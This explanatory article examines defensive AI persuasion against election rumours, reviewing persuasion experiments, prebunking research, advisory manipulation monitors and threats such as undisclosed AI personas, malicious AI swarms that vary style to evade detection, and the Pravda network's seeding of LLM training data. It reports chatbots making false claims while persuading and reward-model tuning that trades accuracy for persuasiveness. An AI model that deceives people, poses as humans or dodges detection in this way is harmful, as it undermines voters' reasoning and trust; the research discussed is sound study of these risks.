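# Defensive AI persuasion against manipulation campaigns: does it work, and can it be justified?

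## What is defensive AI persuasion?

Defensive AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change or protect people's beliefs to counter a hostile influence campaign. Such a campaign is an organised attempt to shift a population's beliefs or behaviour by deception or manipulation. Most of the systems are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write an argument in seconds and adapt it to the other person's replies. Governments, researchers and civic groups have begun to test them against election rumours, conspiracy theories and false claims about vaccines.

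A typical occasion for defensive AI persuasion arose during the American midterm elections of November 2026, when social media posts claimed that touchscreen voting machines in several states were flipping votes from Democrats to Republicans. Election officials attributed almost all of these complaints to user error or to a miscalibrated screen that staff can easily fix, according to the Associated Press fact check *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026). Constan (2026), in *Dispelling Unfounded Claims About Voting Machine Issues*, found no evidence of deliberate switching and added that voters in nearly the whole country can review a paper ballot before they cast it.

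Suppose a county election office wants to use an LLM to answer the rumour. It could publish an LLM-written warning, offer voters a chatbot, or use AI to reply directly to the posts. It could also give voters an AI tool that flags manipulation while they chat or read. Or it could run AI personas that pose as local residents and argue against the rumour without disclosing that they are AI.

### Five forms, from the most open to the most hidden

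These options differ in how much the listener knows about who is speaking and why, and in how easily the listener can decline. The flagging tool is the mildest on both counts. Researchers build it as an advisory monitor, a second AI that watches a conversation and privately warns the user of manipulation without blocking anything. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs in the browser. A classifier checks each turn of the user's chat with another AI for five manipulative patterns, including flattery and favouritism towards a brand, and an animated dog alerts the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that explains more: it names the kind of pressure in a chatbot's reply, highlights the wording, suggests a possible hidden incentive and can show how an assistant without that incentive might have answered. Neither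 tool deals with election rumours, but a version that did could warn a voter that a message about voting machines plays on fear, without taking a position on the machines. Its makers would still have some influence, because they would decide what counts as manipulation.

A chatbot also waits for the voter to start, but it argues about the subject itself. The University of Maryland's VIOLETS answers questions from voters in one Maryland county. When a voter types a question, the system searches a store of pages from the state and county election boards, picks the seven passages closest in meaning and passes them to an LLM as the basis for its answer. A filter then removes any link that is not on an official list. The team's safety tests include claims about voting-machine tampering, and the team hypothesizes that using the chatbot will reduce conspiracy beliefs about elections. That aim makes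 VIOLETS a persuasion tool as well as an information service. BallotBot, which the Arizona Secretary of State's Office relaunched for the 2026 elections, is closer to a pure information service. It covers registration deadlines, ballot tracking and similar matters, and StateScoop remarked that a tool with such limited, prescribed options does not require AI.

A published warning reaches people who never asked for it, though they can scroll past. If they read it before they encounter the rumour, it is prebunking (also called inoculation), which exposes people to a weakened or explained form of a falsehood or trick. The same text is debunking, the correction of a false belief, when readers already believe the rumour. Neither needs AI. For example, in *Five False Election Rumors to Watch For*, Edlin (2026) warned American voters two months before the midterms that familiar rumours would return.

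LLMs make defensive messages faster to write. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, gave a model an article that argued for an election myth and answers to common questions from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, then asked it to write a text that would protect readers against the myth. They edited the instructions until the output needed no further changes, then reused them for five myths, including one about voting machines. Election offices already draft routine posts with AI. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026), a guide for officials, requires staff to review every draft and suggests a notice that the text was "initially generated with AI assistance". Without such a notice, readers know that a post comes from the election office but not that AI drafted it.

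Replies to posts are more intrusive, because they publicly single out someone who did not ask for them. So far, ordinary users do this more visibly than election offices. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) studies how people on X call on Grok, the platform's built-in LLM, to correct false claims, including election denial. Some users ask Grok under the post whether the claim is true, and others paste its assessment into a reply. Everyone can see that an AI is involved, and the person who posted the claim can ignore the reply but can't keep it out of the thread.

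If an election office uses undisclosed AI personas, a voter who argues about touchscreen voting machines with what seems to be a friendly neighbour cannot discount the neighbour's words as official messaging or refuse to talk to a machine, because she doesn't know she has reason to do either. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for organised efforts to mislead audiences through multiple fake accounts that conceal their nature. An election office that posted as several invented residents would come very close to that description, even if everything they posted about voting machines were true.

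Openness about AI persuasion has two parts. Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Intent disclosure means telling them that somebody has instructed the AI to persuade them, and of what. Labeling a chatbot "AI assistant" provides only identity disclosure.

AI countermeasures that only detect a campaign or change what people can see are not defensive persuasion, because they do not try to convince anyone. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) surveys proposals that include early-warning systems, automatic removal of posts and, as a last resort, bans on the people who posted them. The paper classes state interventions of this kind as epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with what people hear or believe, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. The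 term fits undisclosed personas very well, but it fits poorly when voters choose to open a chatbot themselves.

### What "defensive" does and does not settle

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion gives the person reasons and evidence to assess. The office persuades rationally when it explains how the machine prints a paper record and where on that record to check the names. Manipulation deceives the person, bypasses their reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, as when the office cites an audit that never took place or hints that only fools worry about touchscreens.

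This definition joins two things that do not obviously belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts philosophers' accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. Nagging and peer pressure, for instance, involve no trickery. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. That covers more cases but leaves open what the two halves have in common. The boundary with rational persuasion is also unclear. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) concede that it is hard to sustain in practice, since many conversations contain both rational persuasion and manipulation. For example, a chatbot might cite the paper record and also flatter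 the voter for asking such a sharp question.

Two further terms describe the content that a defender wants to counter. The European Commission defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, and disinformation as such content when someone spreads it to deceive or for economic or political gain. A voter who presses the wrong spot on a screen and posts an alarmed video is spreading misinformation, but the same video becomes disinformation when an activist who knows the explanation reposts it anyway. Neither post alone amounts to a campaign, which the EEAS defines as a coherent set of incidents, over a period of time, with a unified objective. The EEAS tracks foreign manipulation, but a hostile influence campaign can also be domestic. An election office that sees the vote-flipping posts multiply may not know whether they are misinformation, disinformation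 or part of a campaign, or whether any campaign is foreign or domestic.

"Defensive" describes the persuader's goal. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, call AI persuasion a dual-use capability because the same systems can spread falsehoods or counter them. A defensive goal does not guarantee that the methods are honest. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) reports that a ballot scanner in Westchester County, New York, malfunctioned on Election Day, and that baseless theories of a plot against Republican voters followed. A chatbot that answered every question about scanners with accurate statements about their reliability, but never mentioned Westchester, would be paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are each true. A truth constraint, an instruction or trained limit that makes an AI persuade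 only with accurate claims, would not by itself prevent this.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide, whatever the result. Outcome harm is damage from what the person ends up believing or doing. If an election office tricks a voter into the correct belief that nobody rigged the ballot scanners, the voter suffers process harm but no outcome harm. Philosophers disagree about whether a good cause can ever excuse process harm.

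### How to read the results

In most persuasion experiments, researchers ask people how strongly they believe a claim, try to persuade them, and ask again. Akbulut and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, and Linegar and colleagues used one from 0 to 10, so one point on the shorter scale equals ten on the longer one. Scale points are easy to confuse with percentage points, which measure a change in a share. If average belief in a vote-flipping rumour drops from 50 to 45 on the 0 to 100 scale, it has dropped five scale points, which could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. If the share of voters who accept the rumour drops from 40% to 30%, it has dropped ten percentage points, which is also a 25% relative reduction.

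Researchers compare studies that use different scales by dividing the change by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a five-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. Following the psychologist Jacob Cohen, researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although a small average shift can matter in a close election.

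Beliefs also change for reasons unrelated to the experiment, so researchers need a control group of people who do not get the treatment but, because of random assignment, resemble on average those who do. The meaning of the result depends on what the control group does instead. In the experiment by Linegar and colleagues, the control group read an AI-written article about return-to-office policies, and afterwards everyone read an article promoting an election myth. A warning could therefore succeed without lowering anyone's belief in the myth, by keeping it from rising as far as in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards with the same slant as the AI's arguments, so their comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In the planned trial of VIOLETS, one group will use the chatbot, another will search official election information,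 and a third will answer filler questions. This will let the University of Maryland team separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the official information in it.

Even a well-designed experiment yields an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how precise it is. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they don't show that there is none. Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This prevents them from trying twenty comparisons and publishing the one with the best result without disclosing the others.

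The last distinction is between the people a persuader sets out to reach and the people it reaches. In an invented example, an election office picks 10,000 voters, invites a random 5,000 to talk to its chatbot and leaves the rest alone. One in ten of those invited opens the chatbot. A week later, all 10,000 voters rate, from 0 to 100, the claim that voting machines flip votes.

| Group | Voters | Average belief |
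|---|---|---|
| Control, no invitation | 5,000 | 40 |
| Invited, all | 5,000 | 39 |
| Invited and opened the chatbot | 500 | 21 |
| Invited and did not open it | 4,500 | 41 |

An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they were reached. Here it compares averages of 39 and 40 and finds an effect of one point, or 0.04 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25. The office would overstate the effect if it compared only its 500 users with the control group and announced a fall of 19 points, because the voters who chose to open the chatbot were already less convinced of the rumour. If they would have averaged 31 without it, the chatbot lowered their belief by ten points, or 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers can't observe that 31 in a real study, but they can calculate the ten-point effect by dividing the one-point effect by the tenth of voters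 who took part, as long as the invitation alone changed no one's mind.

Both figures are correct. Ten points is the effect of the conversation on people who have it, and one point is the average effect of the office's invitation across the county. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20 points for those who opened the chatbot and from about 0 to 2 for everyone invited, so the larger figure is no more certain than the smaller.

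Neither figure shows whether anyone behaved differently. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that most studies in the field treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude. They point out that communication researchers also look for changes in behaviour, lasting changes in belief and new habits of seeking information.

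### Three questions before a decision

To decide what to do, the election office must know whether the threat is real, whether its response would work and whether it may use that response. Each question needs different evidence. A rumour can spread widely without being a threat, since millions of people may see it but few may be persuaded or kept from voting. Officials told AP that complaints about touchscreens were no more numerous in 2026 than in earlier years, despite the attention online. Even if the threat is real, a given response may fail, perhaps because the voters who believe the rumour never open an official chatbot.

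Whether defensive persuasion is permissible depends partly on who is doing it. Lahmann and colleagues note that a platform that moderates posts has a contract with its users, while a state has none with its citizens and needs a separate legal basis. The answers to the other two questions also matter, since an intrusive measure is hard to call proportionate when the danger is doubtful or the remedy weak, but they do not settle whether it is permissible. Undisclosed personas, for example, might be the most effective of the five forms because voters do not know what they are talking to, which would be as much a reason to reject them as to use them. Lahmann and colleagues argue that where evidence of harm is inconclusive, a state might still invoke the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious danger before there is proof of it, but only with a basis in law and in strict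 proportion to the rights at stake.

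## How much do hostile influence campaigns change what people think?

A defence can prevent no more harm than the campaign would have caused. That harm is easy to overstate because news reports usually give exposure, the number of people shown a message. A person can see a post and disbelieve it, or believe it and still vote as planned, so researchers have to measure belief change and votes separately.

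### What the Russian campaign of 2016 achieved

The best-known campaign took place before the US presidential election of 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users, who answered questions between April 2016 and the eve of the election and said afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

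By a rough estimate, 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds over eight months. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

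The team then found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian posts in people's feeds and changes in their views on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. For all but one of 18 measures of attitude and perceived polarisation, the team could exclude effects above 0.2 standard deviations. Smaller effects could still matter, but the estimates were much closer to zero, at about 0.05. For votes, the estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so it is unlikely that these posts decided even one close state, but the data don't quite rule it out.

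The study covers one platform and leaves out the hacking of political opponents, another part of the Russian effort. The team could see which posts appeared in a user's feed but not which ones the user read. Because users weren't randomly assigned to receive the posts, Eady and colleagues stress that they can't confidently call the relationships causal, whether positive, negative or zero.

### Why causation and attribution are hard to show

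Researchers cannot expose a random half of a country to a foreign campaign, so they have no control group for measuring its effect. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio recording appeared in which the pro-EU candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. His rival Robert Fico won, and much of the press treated the recording as decisive. Lahmann and colleagues point out that Russian influence efforts in Slovakia were long established and that only 18% of the electorate trusted the government. Without those conditions, they argue, the recording would probably have attracted little attention. In Romania, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after intelligence services described a months-long campaign for the nationalist candidate Călin Georgescu. Many Romanian voters were already furious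 with the main parties, which they saw as corrupt. In neither country do observers know who would have come first without the campaign.

It is also hard to attribute changes in belief to a foreign campaign, because many of the most damaging false stories begin at home and foreign actors then amplify them. Suppose an American voter posts an alarmed video of a voting machine's touchscreen and a Russian account reposts it. Some viewers would have seen the video anyway, and some would have believed the rumour without any video. To measure the foreign campaign's effect, a researcher would have to separate it from what would have happened without the campaign, which Lahmann and colleagues think will often be impossible.

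Researchers may also have looked for the wrong effect. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, accept that earlier work found no change in attitudes or votes, but argue that Russian operations also try to direct the public's attention to particular issues and shape how people discuss them. They measure this agenda-setting effect, rather than belief change, in a case of narrative laundering, in which a campaign passes its story through other outlets to hide where it came from. A campaign could succeed on this measure without changing any voter's opinions. For example, an election office might face a week of public argument about touchscreens that crowds out every other issue.

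### What a conversation with an AI adds

The Russian accounts of 2016 mostly reached people through short posts that other users had shared. An LLM can instead argue with each person individually, for as long as the person keeps replying. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes such conversations persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

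Across setups, conversations with a model moved people's views by an average of 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, relative to the control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. When the team contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The team then varied the model, its training and its instructions. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. One of the team's own post-training methods used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift the listener most. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

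| Lever | Persuasion (scale points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 | higher, if post-training is the same |

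Personalisation, which many commentators had feared most, added only 0.4 points. The effective methods all made the AI produce more checkable claims per conversation, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. With the most persuasive settings combined, the team estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

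The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people, since one large model told to use fabricated information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that needs a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones. A hostile operator who wants only to persuade can tolerate this loss of accuracy, but a defender can't. The operator also doesn't need an expensive model. With the reward model, the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about six points to nine, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

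People's agreement with policy statements is easier to change than their loyalty to a candidate. For a *Nature* paper published in December 2025, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that conversations of three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. The effect was larger among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, opponents moved about ten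 points, perhaps because fewer of them had firmly made up their minds.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That comparison needs care, because a voter who warms to Harris by four points out of 100 may still vote for Trump. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in 25 respondents in the United States and about one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention after the conversation. Respondents stated these intentions minutes after the chat, and nobody checked how they later voted.

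The chatbots also made false claims, although they were instructed to stick to facts, and those that supported right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). So the chatbots had an effect even without the concealment a hostile campaign would normally use.

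### AI against expert human persuaders

A hostile state could always hire people to argue, as Russia did in 2016. AI makes the threat worse only if it is better, cheaper or faster than those people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. Participants discussed a British policy proposal by text with an AI or a human, while a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

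Randomly chosen online workers moved people 4.7 points and professional canvassers moved them 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 after choosing the topics themselves and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AI moved people 13.9 points across the first two experiments. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The team then let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations, which narrowed the gap between them and the AI to 4.1 points.

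Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead over debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard. The AI also changed behaviour in the short term. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers with fundraising experience raised them by 7 pence.

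These effects had mostly faded when the team contacted participants in the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An attack that relies on a single conversation would therefore do the most damage shortly before a vote, when a defender also has the least time to respond.

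### Why some researchers think the alarm is overblown

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay are among the researchers who consider fears about generative AI and elections overblown. Lahmann and colleagues cite their work as evidence of only modest effects and set out the wider sceptical case. They argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe, so most political falsehoods reinforce existing views instead of winning over the undecided. Family, social ties and economic grievances also shape political beliefs over many years, and any new messages have to compete with these influences. AI makes false articles cheaper to produce, but that matters little if nobody wanted more of them. Lahmann and colleagues also cite a study by Wack and colleagues, which found that AI helped its users publish more misleading content but did not make the articles more persuasive than human ones.

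The conversation experiments weaken part of this case, since many people who disagreed with a proposal changed their minds, at least for a while. But the experiments do not address the point about attention, because the researchers paid people to take part. Outside a survey, few voters may want to spend a quarter of an hour debating policy with a machine. Both Hackenburg papers acknowledge this, and the 2026 paper adds that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade those people.

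Low take-up limits the effect of an attack just as it limited the effect of the election office's chatbot invitation. Suppose a hostile operator draws 1% of a county's voters into a conversation as effective as those in the 2026 experiments. Those voters move 12.9 points, but the county's average moves only 0.13, and by the following year about 0.02. To move the average by one point, even briefly, the operator would need to draw in almost 8% of voters. A campaign could do better if it talked to the same people repeatedly or found the undecided voters in a close race. On these numbers, though, the sceptics are right that a very persuasive AI can have a very small effect on an electorate. An election office planning its defences should worry at least as much about how many voters a campaign reaches as about how persuasive its AI is.

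### Two ways to gain reach

A campaign can gain reach by getting its story into the chatbots that people already use. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that in 2024 had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president.

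The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, attributes this to a data void, which arises when a claim is so new that no reliable source has addressed it. She adds that nobody knows whether Storm-1516 was targeting the chatbots or simply benefited from them. Other operations do seem to target chatbots. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, apparently so that programs collecting training text for LLMs will pick them up.

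The Talarico case is good evidence of reach and of a weakness in the chatbots, but it is no evidence that beliefs changed. Nobody has shown how many viewers or chatbot users believed the accusation, let alone voted differently because of it. The case does suggest that AI companies could defend against such campaigns without persuasion, by making their chatbots tell users when a claim is new and thinly sourced.

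Influence campaigns can also reach people through fake neighbours. Schroeder and colleagues forecast malicious AI swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a common goal in varied voices, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. To spread the voting-machine rumour, a swarm might spend a year in a county's gardening and school groups. In the week of the election, forty of its personas could each mention a cousin who saw their vote flip on the screen. They wouldn't need to win an argument, because people take the opinions of those around them as evidence, and forty apparently independent reports look far stronger than one account posting forty times. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and a swarm could vary its style and timing to avoid them.

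Schroeder and colleagues present this as a forecast. They say the harms depend on how platforms recommend and moderate content, and they expect some people to respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. The persuasion experiments do not test the forecast, because each participant talked to one partner rather than a simulated crowd. The lack of a well-documented large swarm is only weak evidence against it, because one could go undetected. Olejnik, who expects AI to transform political persuasion, wrote in *Weaponising AI* in January 2026 that to his knowledge no state agency or platform systematically identifies large influence operations that rely heavily on AI.

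If the forecast is right, building a friendly swarm would not be enough to counter a hostile one. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the hostile swarm would have an advantage, because platforms often reward outrage and fear, and because an honest defender cannot use the deception and impersonation that make a hostile swarm effective.

### Harm without persuasion

A campaign can also do damage when it convinces nobody of its message. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of argument about whether Russia had chosen the president added to doubts about the electoral system, and those doubts may have made people readier to accept claims of fraud in 2020. They did not measure this effect, which would be hard to separate from everything else that lowered trust in those years. If it was real,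 it would explain how a campaign with no detectable influence on votes could still have helped its sponsors.

AI could make this easier. Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to welcome exposure, since the news that a forum is full of bots can spread as much confusion as the bots themselves. Real people may then have to prove they are human, and opponents can discredit them by calling them fake. Swarms could also harass journalists, officials or candidates until they withdraw from public life, which would remove them from the debate without changing anyone's opinion of what they said.

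A county election office could add to the distrust if it publicly called every suspected foreign post an attack on the vote. Its chatbot could persuade a voter that a touchscreen didn't flip her choice, but it would do little for a voter who has concluded that nobody online is real, because she would have no reason to trust the chatbot either.

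## Does warning people before they meet a falsehood work?

Prebunking is attractive mainly because a campaign that strikes just before a vote leaves little time for corrections. An election office can send out a warning in September about a rumour it expects in November. But the warning may make people suspicious of everything they read, including accurate news, which would add to the distrust that some campaigns aim to create.

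### Inoculation theory

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied "cultural truisms", his term for beliefs that almost everyone held and nobody questioned, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He suspected they would be easy to overturn, because his students had never heard an argument against them and so had never practised defending them. In experiments with Demetrios Papageorgis, some students read arguments supporting a truism, while others read a few arguments against it, with replies. When the students later read a strong attack on the truism, the second group held on to their belief better. McGuire also found some protection against arguments that the replies had not covered.

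He compared the method to vaccination. In a prebunk for the rumour about touchscreen voting machines, the threat would be a warning that somebody may try to mislead voters about the machines, which gives them a reason to prepare. The weakened dose would be a brief mention of a video that seems to show a machine switching a vote. The refutation would explain that a miscalibrated screen can register the wrong name and that voters can check the paper record before casting their ballots. Voters could then reuse that explanation when they see the real video.

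McGuire was protecting beliefs his students already held, an advantage election offices rarely have. Rumours about rigged machines have circulated for years, so a warning will reach many people who already half believe them. Researchers call warning people after they have met a falsehood therapeutic inoculation, and in practice it overlaps with debunking.

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) distinguishes issue-based inoculation, which targets a particular falsehood, from technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognise the tricks that many falsehoods share. The best-known example of the second kind is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players build a following by spreading misinformation and learn six techniques along the way, including impersonation, conspiracy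 theories and emotional language. Other researchers use short videos, which Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues also tested on YouTube in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Warnings can also cover AI persuaders.

An issue-based warning has to wait until someone has identified the rumour. A technique-based one can come much earlier, but it works only if falsehoods have recognisable signs that accurate content lacks. The psychologist Tom Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that opinions differ on whether such signs exist. An honest election official may also use emotional language, for instance when a voter's ballot really has gone missing.

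### Better judgement or general suspicion?

Prebunks make people less likely to believe false content, at least in the short term. The meta-analysis *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants. On average, prebunking reduced the perceived credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's willingness to share it by 0.23. But these figures cover only misleading content, so they would look the same if people had come to distrust every headline.

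Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. It assumes that each headline gives the reader some impression of how true it is. True headlines seem truer on average, but the impressions overlap, so the reader sets a cut-off and accepts whatever lies above it. Discernment, or d′, is the distance between the average impressions that true and false headlines make, measured in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the reader sets the cut-off.

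In an invented example, a voter judges 100 true and 100 false headlines before playing a prebunking game and again afterwards.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 95 | 70 | 25 | 1.1 |
| After, if she is only more suspicious | 80 | 40 | 40 | 1.1 |
| After, if she is more discerning | 95 | 40 | 55 | 1.9 |

If the voter only becomes more suspicious, she rejects 30 more false headlines but also 15 more true ones. A researcher who subtracted the number of true headlines rejected from the number of false ones rejected would see the difference grow from 25 to 40 and report better discernment. But the voter's d′ stays at 1.1, because she has only moved her cut-off.

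This kind of suspicion can do more harm than good, because most news is true. Suppose 5 of every 100 posts in the voter's feed are false. With her stricter cut-off, she rejects one or two additional false posts and about 14 additional true ones.

When people rate headlines on a scale from 1 to 7, researchers can use receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which makes fewer assumptions. They treat each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off, calculate the shares of true and false headlines rated above it, and plot one share against the other. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who rates every true headline above every false one.

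In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) re-analyzed data from five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. Most of the original researchers had compared average ratings and concluded that the games worked. The re-analysis found that players rated all news as less true, but did not get better at telling true news from false when the two kinds of headline were comparable. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could be worse than doing nothing, because a person who stops believing accurate evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may do more damage than one who believes that 5G towers cause the disease.

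An independent experiment supported them. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports how four teams of Canadian undergraduates each repeated one of the original studies, with 353 participants in total. Half played Bad News and half played Tetris, and everyone rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing. The original study included only three true tweets, too few to test well whether belief in accurate news also fell. Among Bad News players, belief in false tweets dropped by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true ones by 0.51. One of the four teams found a slightly larger drop for false tweets than for true ones, but the combined data showed no improvement in discernment.

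Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Its hierarchical model estimated the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together, so that small, noisy experiments didn't count for too much. Both games and videos improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious in general.

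Stafford finds this persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments come from the extended research group that promotes the theory. If the group's false headlines tend to show clearer signs of manipulation than real-world ones, people could learn to spot them without getting better at judging real news. More experiments of the same kind would not reveal this. He also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, in which prebunking and other interventions made people more sceptical without making them more discerning.

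The choice of headlines has misled researchers at least once. A study of 1,002 people in India found that playing Bad News improved discernment by 0.45 standard deviations, one of the largest effects on record. But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. Neither discernment nor response bias changed measurably. However, their sample was too small to detect an effect much below 0.3 standard deviations, and each test contained only two true headlines.

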